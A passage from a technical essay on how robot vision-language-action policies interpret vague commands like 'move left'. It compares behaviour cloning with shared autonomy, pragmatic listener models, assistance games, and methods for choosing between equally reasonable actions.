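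A comparison network that learned from the same ten runs to output the robot's movements directly failed completely. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because its mistakes in unfamiliar positions go straight to the robot, whereas π0.5 still turns the small noise network's mistaken noise into a plausible movement.

### Where the preference resides

The arm shows the same tendencies whether the direction is given in words or numbers. The simplest explanation is that these tendencies come from the distribution of actions the policy has learned for a given scene, p(a | o), and that a direction in either form selects part of that distribution.

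The preference doesn't depend on the flow either. The person who steered Chen and colleagues' robot used the version built on OpenVLA, which picks its movements from a vocabulary. It has no starting noise and no steps to reverse, so step error cannot explain its descent towards the carrot. Both policies, however, were trained on demonstrations in which people moved their grippers towards objects to grasp them.

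This evidence is limited because three people worked on both papers and the policies learned from different recordings. π0.5 is also trained to follow task commands, so its distribution of actions may not reflect the scene alone.

The two ways of giving a direction should also differ in how much they depend on Gemini's wording of the labels. In the formula, "move left" selects the carrot because that phrase is common on frames of carrot grasps. Flow reversal reaches the carrot because the policy's usual way of grasping it resembles a leftward motion. It doesn't use the phrase, so it mostly doesn't depend on the wording.

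One could test this on a single policy, Chen and colleagues' version of π0.5, which follows motion commands and also has a flow that can be reversed. Two runs would start from the same image. In one, the policy would receive the text "move left". In the other, it would receive neutral text together with a level leftward motion passed through the flow. The experimenter would measure how far the gripper descends in each run, then repeat both without the carrot. If the descent comes from the scene, it should appear in both runs with the carrot and largely disappear without it.

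A second stage would retrain the policy on the same recordings with different labels, for instance by removing "move left" from every frame that leads to a grasp. The formula predicts that the text command would then lose most of its downward pull, while the reversed motion would still sink towards the carrot. If the text command kept its pull, the wording of the labels would matter less than the formula implies, and the downward motion would come almost entirely from the image.

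Another test would isolate how step error affects flow reversal. *UniSteer* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also runs a flow-matching policy backwards, but to find the noise that reproduces a person's correction as faithfully as possible. The paper proves that each action comes from exactly one noise if the velocity changes smoothly enough from point to point. The policy can therefore produce even a rigid leftward slide, though the noise for it may be very improbable.

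To find that noise, Lu and colleagues undo each step more carefully. Given the point y after a step, they look for the earlier point x that satisfies

x = y − h × u(x, s | o)

Because x appears on both sides of the equation, it can be found by repeated guessing. The first guess is x = y, and putting each guess into the right-hand side gives the next. The guesses converge if the steps are small enough relative to how sharply the velocity varies. Plain flow reversal makes this substitution only once, using the first guess.

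Repeating the guess until it settles, while still using ten steps, should return the level motion almost exactly. If step error turns a crude motion into a useful one, the robot's success rate should then fall to about the rate for executing the crude motion directly. If the rate stayed higher, something else would have to explain the improvement, such as the parts of the motion that the policy fills in from random noise.

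## How is this different from working out what the speaker wants?

A cloned policy has no model of the speaker, although its task posterior resembles a listener's judgment about which task the person probably has in mind, given the scene and the words. The term p(l | o, t) reflects only how often Gemini attached a command to frames of task t, not what someone who wanted that task would say. Other robots do use an explicit model of the person giving the commands, and roboticists were building them long before VLAs existed. Both kinds of robot can respond to "move left" by moving down toward the carrot, but in some scenes they would pick up different objects.

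### A joystick push as evidence

In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while a program adjusts or adds to the steering. This helps because a robot arm can usually move along three axes and rotate about each of them, while a joystick often has only two axes. Someone who pushes the joystick left leaves most of the arm's movement unspecified, as does someone who types "move left".

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, describe the help as a blend of two movements:

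robot's movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the movement that the person's input asks for, and P is the movement towards the goal the program predicts. The number α ranges from 0, where the person controls the arm directly, as with a game pad, to 1, where the prediction has full control. Dragan and Srinivasa propose making α depend on how good the prediction is.

To make the prediction, the program lists the possible goals, such as the objects on the table, and calculates the probability of each from the person's input so far. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, use Bayes' rule for this. With g for a goal, x for the arm's position and j for a push of the joystick, their update is

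p(g | j₁, …, jₙ) ∝ p(g) × p(j₁ | x₁, g) × … × p(jₙ | xₙ, g)

The factors p(j | x, g) come from a model of the user, which assumes people steer fairly efficiently. The less efficient a push is for reaching a goal, the less likely someone with that goal is to make it. Suppose the carrot on the left and the cube on the right each start with a probability of 0.5. If someone who wants the carrot pushes left 60% of the time, and someone who wants the cube does so 10% of the time, one push left raises the carrot's probability to 0.86 and a second raises it to 0.97.

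This is the closest precedent for "move left". The robot treats the direction as evidence about a goal, then supplies the parts of the movement that the direction leaves out. In a trial that Javdani and colleagues illustrate, a push to the left raised the probability that the user wanted an object on that side. Once one object was clearly the most likely, the robot's hand rotated into position to grasp it, though the user had not asked for any rotation.

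The joystick program's update also has the same form as the task posterior, a prior multiplied by the probability of the signal given the goal. But the program gets that probability by assuming efficient steering, while a cloned policy relies on the frequency of labels. The program also keeps track of every push, whereas the policy that Chen and colleagues trained receives only the current image and command.

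Another difference is that Javdani and colleagues deliberately left the robot's own movements out of the evidence. A program that counted them would grow more confident in whatever goal it already favoured, because it had moved the arm that way. A cloned policy lacks this safeguard because a single image doesn't show who moved the arm, so its early preferences can reinforce themselves.

Finding the best movement while the goal is uncertain means solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Exact solutions are generally impractical to compute, so Javdani and colleagues used an approximation called hindsight optimisation. For each possible movement and goal, the program calculates the total penalty for finishing the job, as if that goal were about to be revealed as the right one. It then averages the penalties across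 goals, weighted by probability, and favours the movement with the lowest average. The arm can therefore help before the goal is clear, for example by moving forward when two possible objects both lie ahead. However, the program never moves just to gather information, because the calculation assumes that the goal will be revealed anyway.

Ten people with robotics experience picked up a canteen, a block and a cup using both hindsight optimisation and a version of the older blend. They were faster with hindsight optimisation and used the joysticks less, but they tended to prefer the blend. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant preferring the blend, 4 no preference and 7 preferring hindsight optimisation. This tendency was not statistically significant, but comments also favoured the blend, and one participant disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

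Confident help towards the wrong object can slow the user down as well as feel odd. In *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) asked eight students to steer a robot to the farther of two objects. In some trials, the program aimed for whichever object was closer to the arm, which at first was the wrong one. These trials took 30 seconds longer on average than trials with the right aim. The wrong aim did the most harm when an aggressive version of the program took control early, and in those trials users clearly preferred a timid version that never took over completely. When the task was hard and the aim was right, they all preferred the aggressive version.

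### Corrections that ignore the scene

Shared autonomy can also take spoken or typed input, and one such system treats "left" in the opposite way from Chen and colleagues' policy. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) presents LILAC, a system in which language changes what the joystick does. After the instruction "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick down might move the hand towards the book. If the book then reaches the shelf at a bad angle, the user can say "tilt down a little bit", and the same stick will then control the tilt.

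Before LILAC processes a sentence, the language model GPT-3 classifies whether the sentence's meaning depends on the scene. If it doesn't, as in Cui and colleagues' example "go left", the program replaces its encoding of the arm and objects with a learned constant. The joystick then controls the same movements regardless of what is on the table.

They chose this mainly to reduce the data they needed, since they had 50 demonstrations of whole tasks and less than two hours of recorded corrections. If the response to "to the left" depended on the scene, they would have had to record it in several scenes, but with the switch, one recording was enough. Chen and colleagues had a much larger collection and could let the network learn how the scene should matter. The words also serve a different purpose. Someone correcting a nearly finished insertion probably wants the robot to move slightly to the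 left, not to grasp a new object.

Twelve people tried LILAC on desk tasks such as opening a drawer and watering a plant. They completed more tasks with it than with a behaviour-cloning policy trained on the same demonstrations, or with a version that accepted no corrections. However, some of them soon controlled the robot mostly through corrections, moving its hand along one axis at a time. If the meaning of "move left" depends on the scene, the user can make fewer of these corrections, but the robot may head for an object they don't want.

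### What else could the speaker have said?

Unlike a joystick user, who can only push, a speaker chooses among many possible commands, and the ones they don't choose can be informative. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes a model of this called the rational speech act (RSA) framework. It has three parts, written here with t for the task the speaker wants and l for the command.

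The **literal listener** takes the words at face value. T(l, t) is 1 if the command is true of the task and 0 if it isn't:

P_Lit(t | l) ∝ T(l, t) × P(t)

The **speaker** favours commands that would lead the literal listener to the right task. The number λ measures how rational, or consistent, the speaker is in this:

P_S(l | t) ∝ P_Lit(t | l)^λ

The **pragmatic listener** works backwards from the command to the task, on the assumption that such a speaker chose it:

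P_L(t | l) ∝ P_S(l | t) × P(t)

Suppose a carrot and a potato both lie to the gripper's left, and the speaker knows that the robot doesn't recognise the word "potato". "Grab the potato" is then useless, which leaves "grab the carrot" and "move left". Suppose also that, before any command is given, the speaker is equally likely to want either object, that both commands take equal effort, and that λ is 1.

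| Command | Literal listener: carrot / potato | Chance that a speaker wanting the carrot says it | Chance that a speaker wanting the potato says it | Pragmatic listener: carrot / potato |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Grab the carrot" | 1 / 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 / 0 |
| "Move left" | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 / 0.75 |

To the literal listener, "move left" fits both objects equally well. A speaker who wants the carrot can name it instead, and does so twice as often as saying "move left", because naming it scores 1 and "move left" scores 0.5. A speaker who wants the potato can only say "move left". The command is therefore three times as likely to come from a speaker who wants the potato as from one who wants the carrot, so the pragmatic listener assigns the potato a probability of 0.75.

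The result depends on each of the assumptions. The same formulas give these values when one of them changes:

| Change to the example | Probability of the potato after "move left" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| The speaker wrongly believes that the robot recognises "potato" | 0.50 |
| The listener can't tell whether the speaker believes this, and gives it even odds | 0.67 |
| The speaker is more consistent (λ = 2) | 0.83 |
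| Naming the carrot takes enough effort to halve the appeal of doing so | 0.67 |
| The carrot starts at 0.8 and the potato at 0.2 | 0.36 |

The second row matters most for robots, because users often don't know which words a policy recognises. A speaker who thinks both names work has no special reason to say "move left" for the potato, so the command no longer makes either object more likely. The third row uses an extension in which the listener infers both the task and the kind of speaker.

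People do reason this way in simple games. Goodman and Frank describe a game with three faces. One has glasses and a hat, one has only glasses, and one has neither. The speaker can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat," and says "my friend has glasses." Participants tend to pick the face with only glasses, and the calculation is the same as for the potato. In a related experiment, participants divided 100 dollars among the possible answers, and their average bets closely matched the model.

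Real speakers follow the model less closely. They often say more than they need to, such as "glasses and no hat", and they speak under time pressure. Goodman and Frank also leave open how a listener should decide which other commands the speaker considered. The speaker could have used any English sentence, such as one asking for "the brown thing next to the carrot", and the calculation requires a great deal of computation as the number of commands and tasks grows.

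*(RSA)^2* (2025) proves that the basic model also gives zero probability to any interpretation that conflicts with the literal one. If a person facing the robot says "move left" but means their own left, the object they want is on the robot's right, and a listener that always takes "left" from the robot's viewpoint rules it out. A cloned policy still gives that object some probability, but only because its labels are imperfect, not because it considers where the speaker stands.

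### Would a cloned policy choose the potato?

A cloned policy would reach 0.75 only if "move left" were three times as common on frames of potato grasps as on frames of carrot grasps. Nothing in Chen and colleagues' labelling process would produce that pattern, because Gemini wrote the commands without regard to which words a robot would recognise. If the arm reached for both vegetables in the same way, both reaches would probably be labelled "move left" about equally often, and the posterior would stay near 0.5.

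Those labels would also contradict the example's premise that the robot doesn't know the word "potato". Recordings of potato grasps would normally come with commands such as "grab the potato", and training on them would teach the policy the word. A robot is most likely not to know the word when its recordings contain no potatoes. The policy then has no potato frames to count and has to rely on how much the object resembles the things people grasp in its recordings. It may well choose the familiar carrot, which the pragmatic listener would be less likely to choose.

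The failed attempts to pick up a screw show the same difference. A person or high-level model that switched to "move left" after them would do so because naming the screw had failed. A pragmatic listener could use that fact to work out what the speaker wants, but the policy can't, because it receives neither the earlier command nor the reason for the change.

If researchers recorded the commands people typed while steering a robot with a limited vocabulary, they would find directions used more often for objects the robot couldn't recognise by name. A policy trained on those commands could learn to favour the unfamiliar object after "move left", without any explicit model of a speaker.

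### Plans as well as words

People also reveal what they want through their actions. If someone has just taken out a potato masher and then says "move left", the masher is better evidence of what they want than the words. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CLIPS that combines both kinds of evidence. CLIPS uses inverse planning, inferring a person's goal by working out which goals would make the observed actions sensible.

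CLIPS assumes that the person has a goal g and a plan π for how both they and the robot will reach it. They mostly follow efficient plans, with some randomness. When they speak, they pick a few important actions from the next part of the plan, and a language model estimates how likely they are to express those actions in the words the robot heard. Leaving out the terms for how the world changes and when people choose to speak, the update is

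P(g, π | actions, words) ∝ P(g, π) × P(actions | π) × P(words | π)

"Actions" here means only the person's actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues exclude the robot's own, as Javdani and colleagues do. Otherwise, a robot that had not moved yet could take its own stillness as a sign that the person didn't need help. CLIPS then chooses the robot's actions to minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal.

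CLIPS can go beyond the literal request because the speaker's plan may include steps the request leaves out. In one test, a player in a grid of locked doors asks for one red key but needs two to reach a red gem, and the system fetches both. In a simulated household, a person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to work out that the person needs three of each.

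| Evidence used in the door puzzles | Probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|
| Actions and words (CLIPS) | 0.74 |
| Words only | 0.55 |
| Actions only | 0.31 |
| GPT-4V, given the instructions and the final image | 0.29 |
| Human participants | 0.67 |

CLIPS also gave better help. In the door puzzles, an assistant that followed the words literally and efficiently needed plans about 1.5 times as long as those of CLIPS. GPT-4V is an early multimodal model, so its score is weak evidence about current ones. Comparing CLIPS with its restricted versions is more informative, since they share the same planner and differ only in the evidence they use.

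CLIPS needs a lot of information in advance. The programmers described each environment in a formal planning language, with four possible goals in the door puzzles and 6 to 12 in the household. The system considers every goal and plan configuration, an approach that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge will fail as the numbers grow. Its modelled speaker also picks important actions at random, regardless of which words the robot recognises. As built, CLIPS would therefore probably not favour the potato from "move left" alone, though the masher would help if the planner had a description of what mashers are for.

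### The most general version

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the interaction between a human and a robot as a game, now often called an assistance game. Both act in a shared world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameter θ that determines what the reward is for. The robot starts with a probability for each value of θ and updates those probabilities based on what the human does. Here θ could specify whether the human wants the carrot or the potato, and "move left" would be one of the human's actions.

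Their main result is that finding the best pair of strategies, one for each player, reduces to solving a POMDP. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) recounts later work showing that, in such a pair, the human acts partly to teach and the robot interprets those actions as teaching. In the potato example, an optimal pair could do better than 0.75 because the human would always name the carrot when they wanted it, so "move left" could only mean the potato. This works only if both players follow the same convention, and a real user has not agreed to one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the theory may overestimate people's strategic skill.

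The calculations are also demanding. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes that even a method exponentially faster than the plain POMDP is too slow to run while the robot is helping someone. Its method gives exact solutions for problems in which a single step resolves the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies players who learn over many rounds. Its efficient algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

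Approximate methods can nevertheless now handle problems much larger than toy examples. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies used around ten possible values of θ or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ in an environment like the game Minecraft. A program can represent that many goals through their structure, without listing each one, so the need for a short list is less of an obstacle than it was when Javdani and colleagues tested three objects on a table. The robot still needs some description of the possible goals and a model of how people pursue them.

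### Whose habits count?

If the robot's list of goals leaves out the one the person has, the robot can get in the way. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues point out in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* that a shared-autonomy program will then keep helping with something else. Their robot checks whether any goal on its list explains the person's input. If none does, it gives control back, watches the person do the new task and adds it to the list.

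The user model can also be wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that some people steered straight towards the goal while others moved along one dimension at a time, and some went over obstacles while others went round. A push to the left from someone who steers straight is strong evidence that they want an object directly to the left, but from someone who moves one dimension at a time, it could equally be the start of a route to an object ahead and to the left. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest adjusting how the model scores movements to fit each user as the robot watches them.

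A cloned policy needs no list of goals and no theory of how people steer or speak. It can learn habits that a programmer would struggle to write down, such as which part of a pot people hold. Chen and colleagues' policy learned the descent towards the carrot from ordinary recordings and generated commands, without anyone programming it. A VLA also works directly from camera images in a cluttered room, which neither the assistance games nor CLIPS does.

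But the habits are those of the people who steered the robots for the recordings, and the link between words and movements comes from Gemini. The current user contributed to neither. If two users type "move left" at the same table, one meaning a small adjustment and the other wanting the potato, the policy gives them the same distribution of movements, and will still do so on the hundredth command unless someone retrains it. An explicit model can adapt during a session because it has a separate term for the user. Its assumptions are also easier to inspect and correct, though that doesn't help a user whose goal is missing from the model.

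### Choosing words for the policy

In a system with a high-level model, that model can do the reasoning about people. It receives the full request and often the history, so it can work out that the user wants the potato. It must then find words that make the policy go to the potato, which is the reverse of the listener's problem. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022) describes a rational speaker as one who chooses words using a model of how the listener will interpret them. Here the listener is the policy, so the high-level model should look for the command l that maximizes p(t | o, l) for the intended task t.

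Chen and colleagues call this a problem of pragmatics and trace most of their system's failures to it. The best command depends on the listener. A pragmatic robot that doesn't know "potato" might respond well to "move left", but a cloned policy may go for the carrot. A speaker who knows this would give the cloned policy the potato's pixel coordinates instead.

Chen and colleagues gave their high-level model, Gemini 3.0, a rough description of the policy that carries out its commands. According to the prompt, the policy may not recognise new objects by name, and "move to the right and grasp" may send it to the wrong object. Gemini also receives its earlier commands and the images that followed, so it can switch to another style of command when one fails. On a set of multi-step tasks, the robot completed 84% of the steps on average when Gemini could choose the style of command, compared with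 64% when Gemini could only name subtasks.

Some of the policy's behavior was harder to discover. After the robot had put an object in the right place, Gemini sometimes gave the correct next step, and the policy picked the same object up again. A command to move away without grasping would often have worked better, but Gemini rarely gave one. Chen and colleagues suggest training high-level models by trial and error with the policy, so that they learn which commands it follows in which situations.

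## What happens when several behaviours are equally reasonable?

One of the pictures Chen and colleagues use to illustrate "reasonable" actions shows a carrot and a cube, both to the gripper's right. They write that the robot could reach for either one when given the command "move right".

Adding a potato to the example table creates the same kind of tie. Suppose it lies on the left with the carrot, and the policy handles potatoes as well as carrots. Each vegetable then has a scene prior of 0.25, half of the 0.5 that the carrot had alone. These numbers are also invented.

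| Task | Scene prior | Chance of the label "move left" | Product | Task posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the carrot | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.45 |
| Grasp the potato | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.45 |
| Grasp the cube | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Return to the resting position | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.06 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) "Move left" still makes a reach for the cube unlikely, but it doesn't distinguish between the two vegetables, because it is an equally common label for both reaches. The arm's next movement depends on how the policy turns two equal probabilities into one movement.

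### Reaching for the space between

Imagine a line running left from the gripper, with the carrot 8 cm forward of it and the potato 8 cm behind it. Half the matching demonstrations end at +8 and half at −8. The simplest kind of policy outputs a single movement, and training minimises the squared distance between that movement and the demonstrated one. If the policy aims for the point m, its average squared error is

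½(m − 8)² + ½(m + 8)² = m² + 64

The error is smallest at m = 0, where it is 64. Aiming for either vegetable would double it to 128. Training therefore teaches the robot to move its gripper straight down the line and close it on bare table, which no demonstrator did.

Training on the absolute distance instead makes the average error 8 at every point from one vegetable to the other, so aiming at the bare table between them scores the same as aiming at the carrot. If slightly more than half of the demonstrations go to the carrot, the best aim is the carrot itself.

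Roboticists have worked on this averaging problem for years. In 2022, Pete Florence and colleagues published implicit behavioural cloning, in which a network scores candidate movements and the robot carries out the best-scoring one. Reaching for either vegetable can score well while reaching for the table between them scores badly. In 2023, Cheng Chi and colleagues published diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a movement step by step, so different noise can lead the robot to different objects. *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026) groups both with flow matching, the method used in π0.5, as ways to sample one behaviour instead of averaging several.

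Flow matching also trains on a squared error, but it averages the velocities that turn noise into a movement, not the finished movements. The average points between the vegetables only at the start, while the sample is still noise. Once the sample has drifted towards the carrot, the average points towards the carrot too. Chen and colleagues' version of OpenVLA picks each number from a fixed list, so it can give high probability to both a step forward and a step back, and almost none to staying on the line.

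Yang measured how much averaging hurts performance in a simple simulation, where policies had to steer past an obstacle to a goal after learning from 400 demonstrations that took one, two or four routes. Yang compared an averaging policy, trained on absolute distance, with five sampling policies. With one route, the averaging policy did about 3 percentage points better. With two routes, the sampling policies' success rate was 72 points higher on average. This gap vanished when the path midway between the two routes also reached the goal, so averaging did harm only when that path failed.

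The advantage of sampling also shrank when the starting position indicated which route to take. Slight variation in the starting position removed most of the advantage, leaving 13 points, and somewhat larger variation eliminated it.

Such hints may explain why the problem is hard to find elsewhere. Yang tried to use the variety of behaviour in the demonstrations to predict how much sampling would help on other simulated tasks. The predictions failed on all six datasets from robomimic, a standard collection of robot demonstrations, and on two further tasks. Yang also cites a 2025 paper by Chaoyi Pan and colleagues that attributes the success of diffusion and similar methods to their randomness and repeated refinement, rather than to their ability to represent several behaviours. Choosing between two equally placed vegetables is probably harder than most cases in recorded robot data.

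### A new choice at every step

A policy that samples its movements reaches for the carrot 45% of the time and for the potato 45% of the time. Either reach looks competent, and an observer can't tell from the movement that the choice was arbitrary. If the policy always takes the most probable movement instead, the choice becomes repeatable but is still arbitrary, since a few extra carrots in the training data could determine it.

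Chen and colleagues' policy makes this choice again at every time step, from a single image. If each choice were an independent coin toss between the vegetables, the probability that five in a row agree would be

2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16

The arm would change target at least once in the other fifteen cases out of sixteen. If it keeps changing, it may stay near the middle line and end up over the same bare table as an arm that follows an averaging policy.

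In practice the choices aren't independent, because each movement towards the carrot changes the next image in a way that makes the carrot a more likely choice again. Suppose the probability of continuing to the same vegetable is 0.7 at the second choice, then 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99. The chance that all five choices agree is then 56%, compared with 6% for independent coin tosses. Most of the risk of switching comes from the early steps, before the arm has clearly moved off the line.

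The length of that early stage depends on the layout. If both vegetables are 40 cm to the left, the paths to them diverge slowly. After 10 cm of travel, the gripper is only 2 cm off the line and the image still fits either target. If the vegetables were on opposite sides of the gripper, the target would be clear after the first centimetre.

The same reinforcement makes a wrong choice hard to undo. In one example from *DeRail* (2026), a robot was reaching for a bowl when its instruction changed to a task at the stove, but it kept moving wholly or partly towards the bowl. The formula can produce this behaviour. Suppose the gripper is close to the carrot, so that the scene prior is 0.9 for the carrot and 0.03 for the potato, and the person says "move back". Even if that label is 15 times as common on potato grasps as on carrot grasps, the odds still favour the carrot by 2 to 1.

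### Acting in chunks

Many policies choose less often because they predict a chunk of movements and execute several before using a new image. In the notation of *SEAM* (2026), a policy predicts H movements and executes the first K, and the remaining H − K overlap with the next chunk. A robot that makes 50 movements per second and executes 25 at a time chooses six times during a three-second reach, instead of 150 times. The arm also travels further between choices, so each new image is more likely to favour one target.

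Chunks make switching between behaviours less frequent, but it can still happen. If a reach takes six chunks and each independently picks one of two equally likely behaviours, all six would match in only one reach in 32 on average. *SEAM* attributes the risk to the new random noise used to generate each chunk, which can produce a behaviour incompatible with the previous one even when the image has barely changed.

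Some ways of joining chunks make this worse. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) describes temporal ensembling as taking a weighted average of the movements where successive chunks overlap. This smooths out small differences, but if one chunk moves toward the carrot and the next toward the potato, the average moves toward the space between them. Real-time chunking instead treats the next chunk as a gap to fill in, so it has to continue the movements already under way.

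The number of movements to execute can also vary with the situation. *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) generates several candidate chunks, predicts the result of each, and executes movements only while the predictions agree. At the example table, the candidates would presumably agree while the arm moved left and diverge where it had to turn forward or back. The robot would then look again, but it would still have no reason to prefer one vegetable.

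A policy that averages several reasonable behaviours can do better when it observes its surroundings more often. On a simulated obstacle course, Yang found that a policy trained on squared error never succeeded when it chose its actions every ten steps and always succeeded when it chose them every two. A likely reason is that a small accidental drift to one side shifts the next average towards that side, provided the policy observes again before it hits the obstacle.

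### How much switching costs

People demonstrating a task may take different snacks first in different recordings, but they rarely switch targets partway through a recording. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy that receives only the current image can't determine which choice it has already made. Their policy, IntentVLA, also receives recent images from the robot's head camera.

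Lian and colleagues tested IntentVLA on a real two-armed robot that had to put four randomly placed snacks into a bag. A policy without a history of images could start towards one snack and turn to another at the next chunk of actions. Over 50 trials each, IntentVLA bagged 1.86 snacks on average, π0.5 bagged 1.44, and the model that IntentVLA extends, which receives only the current image, bagged 1.20. IntentVLA bagged all four snacks in only 3 trials. The comparison with the model it extends is more informative than the one with π0.5, because the two share a base model and training data. However, Lian and colleagues counted snacks, not changes of target, so the history may have helped in other ways, for example when an arm hid a snack from the camera.

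Sometimes several actions still seem equally reasonable after the robot starts moving. In a simulated task from the same paper, a robot holding a slice of bread must either put it in a skillet or return it to a plate, depending on what has already happened. The instruction is the same in both cases, and the images are nearly identical. Lian and colleagues built 12 tasks of this kind. To check how similar the images were, they found the five closest matches to each one, and about half of those matches required a different next step.

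| What the policy receives | Average success on the 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 9.0% |
| Also the last 4 images | 10.4% |
| Also 4 images spread over the last 16 | 28.1% |
| IntentVLA's summary of recent images | 45.8% |

The second and third rows use the same number of extra images, so the time span the images cover seems to matter more than their number. History can also distract the robot when the current image already shows what to do. On one such task, putting a spoon on a towel in simulation, success fell from 83.0% to 70.8% with IntentVLA.

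Another remedy is to choose once and keep to the choice. Yang's policy, ElevateHead, sorts the demonstrations into families with similar paths and learns where the families diverge. At the first point of divergence, it picks a family at random, in the proportions it has learned. It then keeps passing that choice to the part of the network that produces movements until the attempt ends.

Yang directly counted changes of route in the obstacle simulation, with widely varied starting positions and a new choice at every step. A version of ElevateHead that seldom committed to a route changed course 1.38 times per attempt, while a later version that usually committed changed course 0.35 times. Success rose from 74% to 91% from the same starting positions.

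The difference was larger in a simulated kitchen. The later version completed all four parts of the task in 45% of attempts and the earlier version in 23%, although both used the same trained networks. Yang attributes the gap mainly to a rule in the earlier version that picked a new family whenever the arm seemed to have stalled. Kitchen work often keeps the arm nearly still, so the rule triggered about four times per attempt when nothing was wrong.

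However, a robot sometimes needs to switch to a different action after it has started. When Yang blocked the chosen route with a wall that the policies couldn't detect, every sampling policy, including ElevateHead, succeeded in only 33% to 48% of attempts. Commitment also doesn't make the choice correct. If someone wanted the potato, a robot that always finishes its reach will still bring the carrot about half the time.

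### A high-level model that changes the command

A high-level model often has the information needed to choose between equally reasonable behaviours, because it receives the whole request and the results of earlier commands. Chen and colleagues compared four arrangements on ten multi-step tasks, scoring each attempt by the share of steps the robot completed.

| What sent commands to the policy | Progress, all tasks | Progress, screw onto plate |
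|---|---|---|
| Gemini, several command styles, with explicit reasoning | 84% | 80% |
| Gemini, several command styles, without it | 78% | 70% |
| Gemini, subtasks only | 64% | 30% |
| Nothing: OpenVLA received the whole task | 48% | 60% |

The choice of styles accounts for most of the gain. The 6-point benefit of reasoning is only slightly larger than its statistical uncertainty, and the effect varies widely between tasks. Reasoning raised progress from 55% to 95% when the robot had to stack pots, but lowered it from 90% to 65% when the stack had to go on a towel.

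On the screw task, a high-level model limited to subtasks did worse than no high-level model at all. The run in which the robot kept grabbing the corn and the mushroom suggests why. After each failure, Gemini correctly identified the object the robot was holding, told it to let go, and then repeated the same command. The unfamiliar word "screw" did little to steer the policy toward any one object, so its choice depended on the scene. Letting go also left the open gripper directly above the dropped object, where grasps of it usually begin. In two of the three retries, the robot picked up the same object again.

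The command that Chen and colleagues suggest, "move up and left", would have changed the wording and also moved the gripper away from the corn and towards the screw, so that the next image favoured a different grasp. Gemini's full set of commands also included one that returns the arm to its starting position when it is stuck or handling the wrong object.

The prompt tells Gemini to switch to another command style if it has used one more than once without progress. In a scene with two bananas, a command that gave the target's position in the image sent the robot to the wrong banana, so Gemini switched to a motion command to move the gripper to the right side of the table. In another case, "Lift the mushroom up" and a command to move down and close the gripper both failed, so Gemini tried giving the mushroom's position instead. No style distinguishes between competing objects every time, so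 much of the benefit comes from being able to switch.

This works only if the high-level model can identify what the person wants. In Gemini's case, the task named the screw as the target. If the whole request is "move left", the high-level model can't choose between equally reasonable actions any better than the policy can, unless it asks the person.

### Labelling the alternatives in training

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) address demonstrations that compete with one another. π0.7 is a VLA that Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. Its training data mix careful demonstrations with clumsy ones, failed attempts and recordings of earlier models at work. Ai and colleagues write that ordinary training on such a mixture would average different behaviours and give poor results. Robot developers often discard the worse recordings to avoid this, but Ai and colleagues keep them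 and add a description of each one to the policy's input.

The description, or metadata, has three parts. One is the length of the recording in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500. Another is a quality score from 1 to 5. The last is a label for whether the robot makes a mistake in that stretch, such as failing to grasp an object. With m for the metadata, a policy trained without them learns the mixture

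p(a | o, l) = Σₘ p(m | o, l) × p(a | o, l, m)

A policy trained with metadata m learns the separate parts of the mixture, p(a | o, l, m), and the operator can choose m. If 40% of the recordings show sloppy folding, a policy that reproduces the mixture should fold sloppily about 40% of the time. A policy that receives the metadata can learn from those recordings what shirts are like and how they move, and still fold well on request. Ai and colleagues always request quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reach.

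These labels don't mention objects, so they wouldn't help the robot choose between the carrot and the potato, but subgoal images might. A separate image generator uses the current camera images and the subtask to produce pictures of how the scene should look when the subtask is complete. These pictures can show details that words leave out, such as how to hold a fridge door handle. Ai and colleagues included subgoal images in a quarter of the training examples, using both real later frames and generated images.

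If the command is only "move left", the tie would arise first in the image generator, whose picture might show the gripper at either vegetable. The picture would then stay in the policy's input for up to four seconds, or until the subtask changed. In four seconds, a robot that makes 50 movements per second would complete eight chunks of 25 movements, all aimed at the same picture. Subgoal images should therefore reduce switching as well, although Ai and colleagues don't report how often the robot changes target. They did find that the images helped with unusual descriptions of objects, such as "the object I would use to eat soup".

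Several comparisons test whether the added information is useful:

- **Removing the metadata.** The policy did worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, with the largest drop in successes per hour. Keeping the metadata but removing the recordings of earlier models at work also made it worse on all of these tasks.
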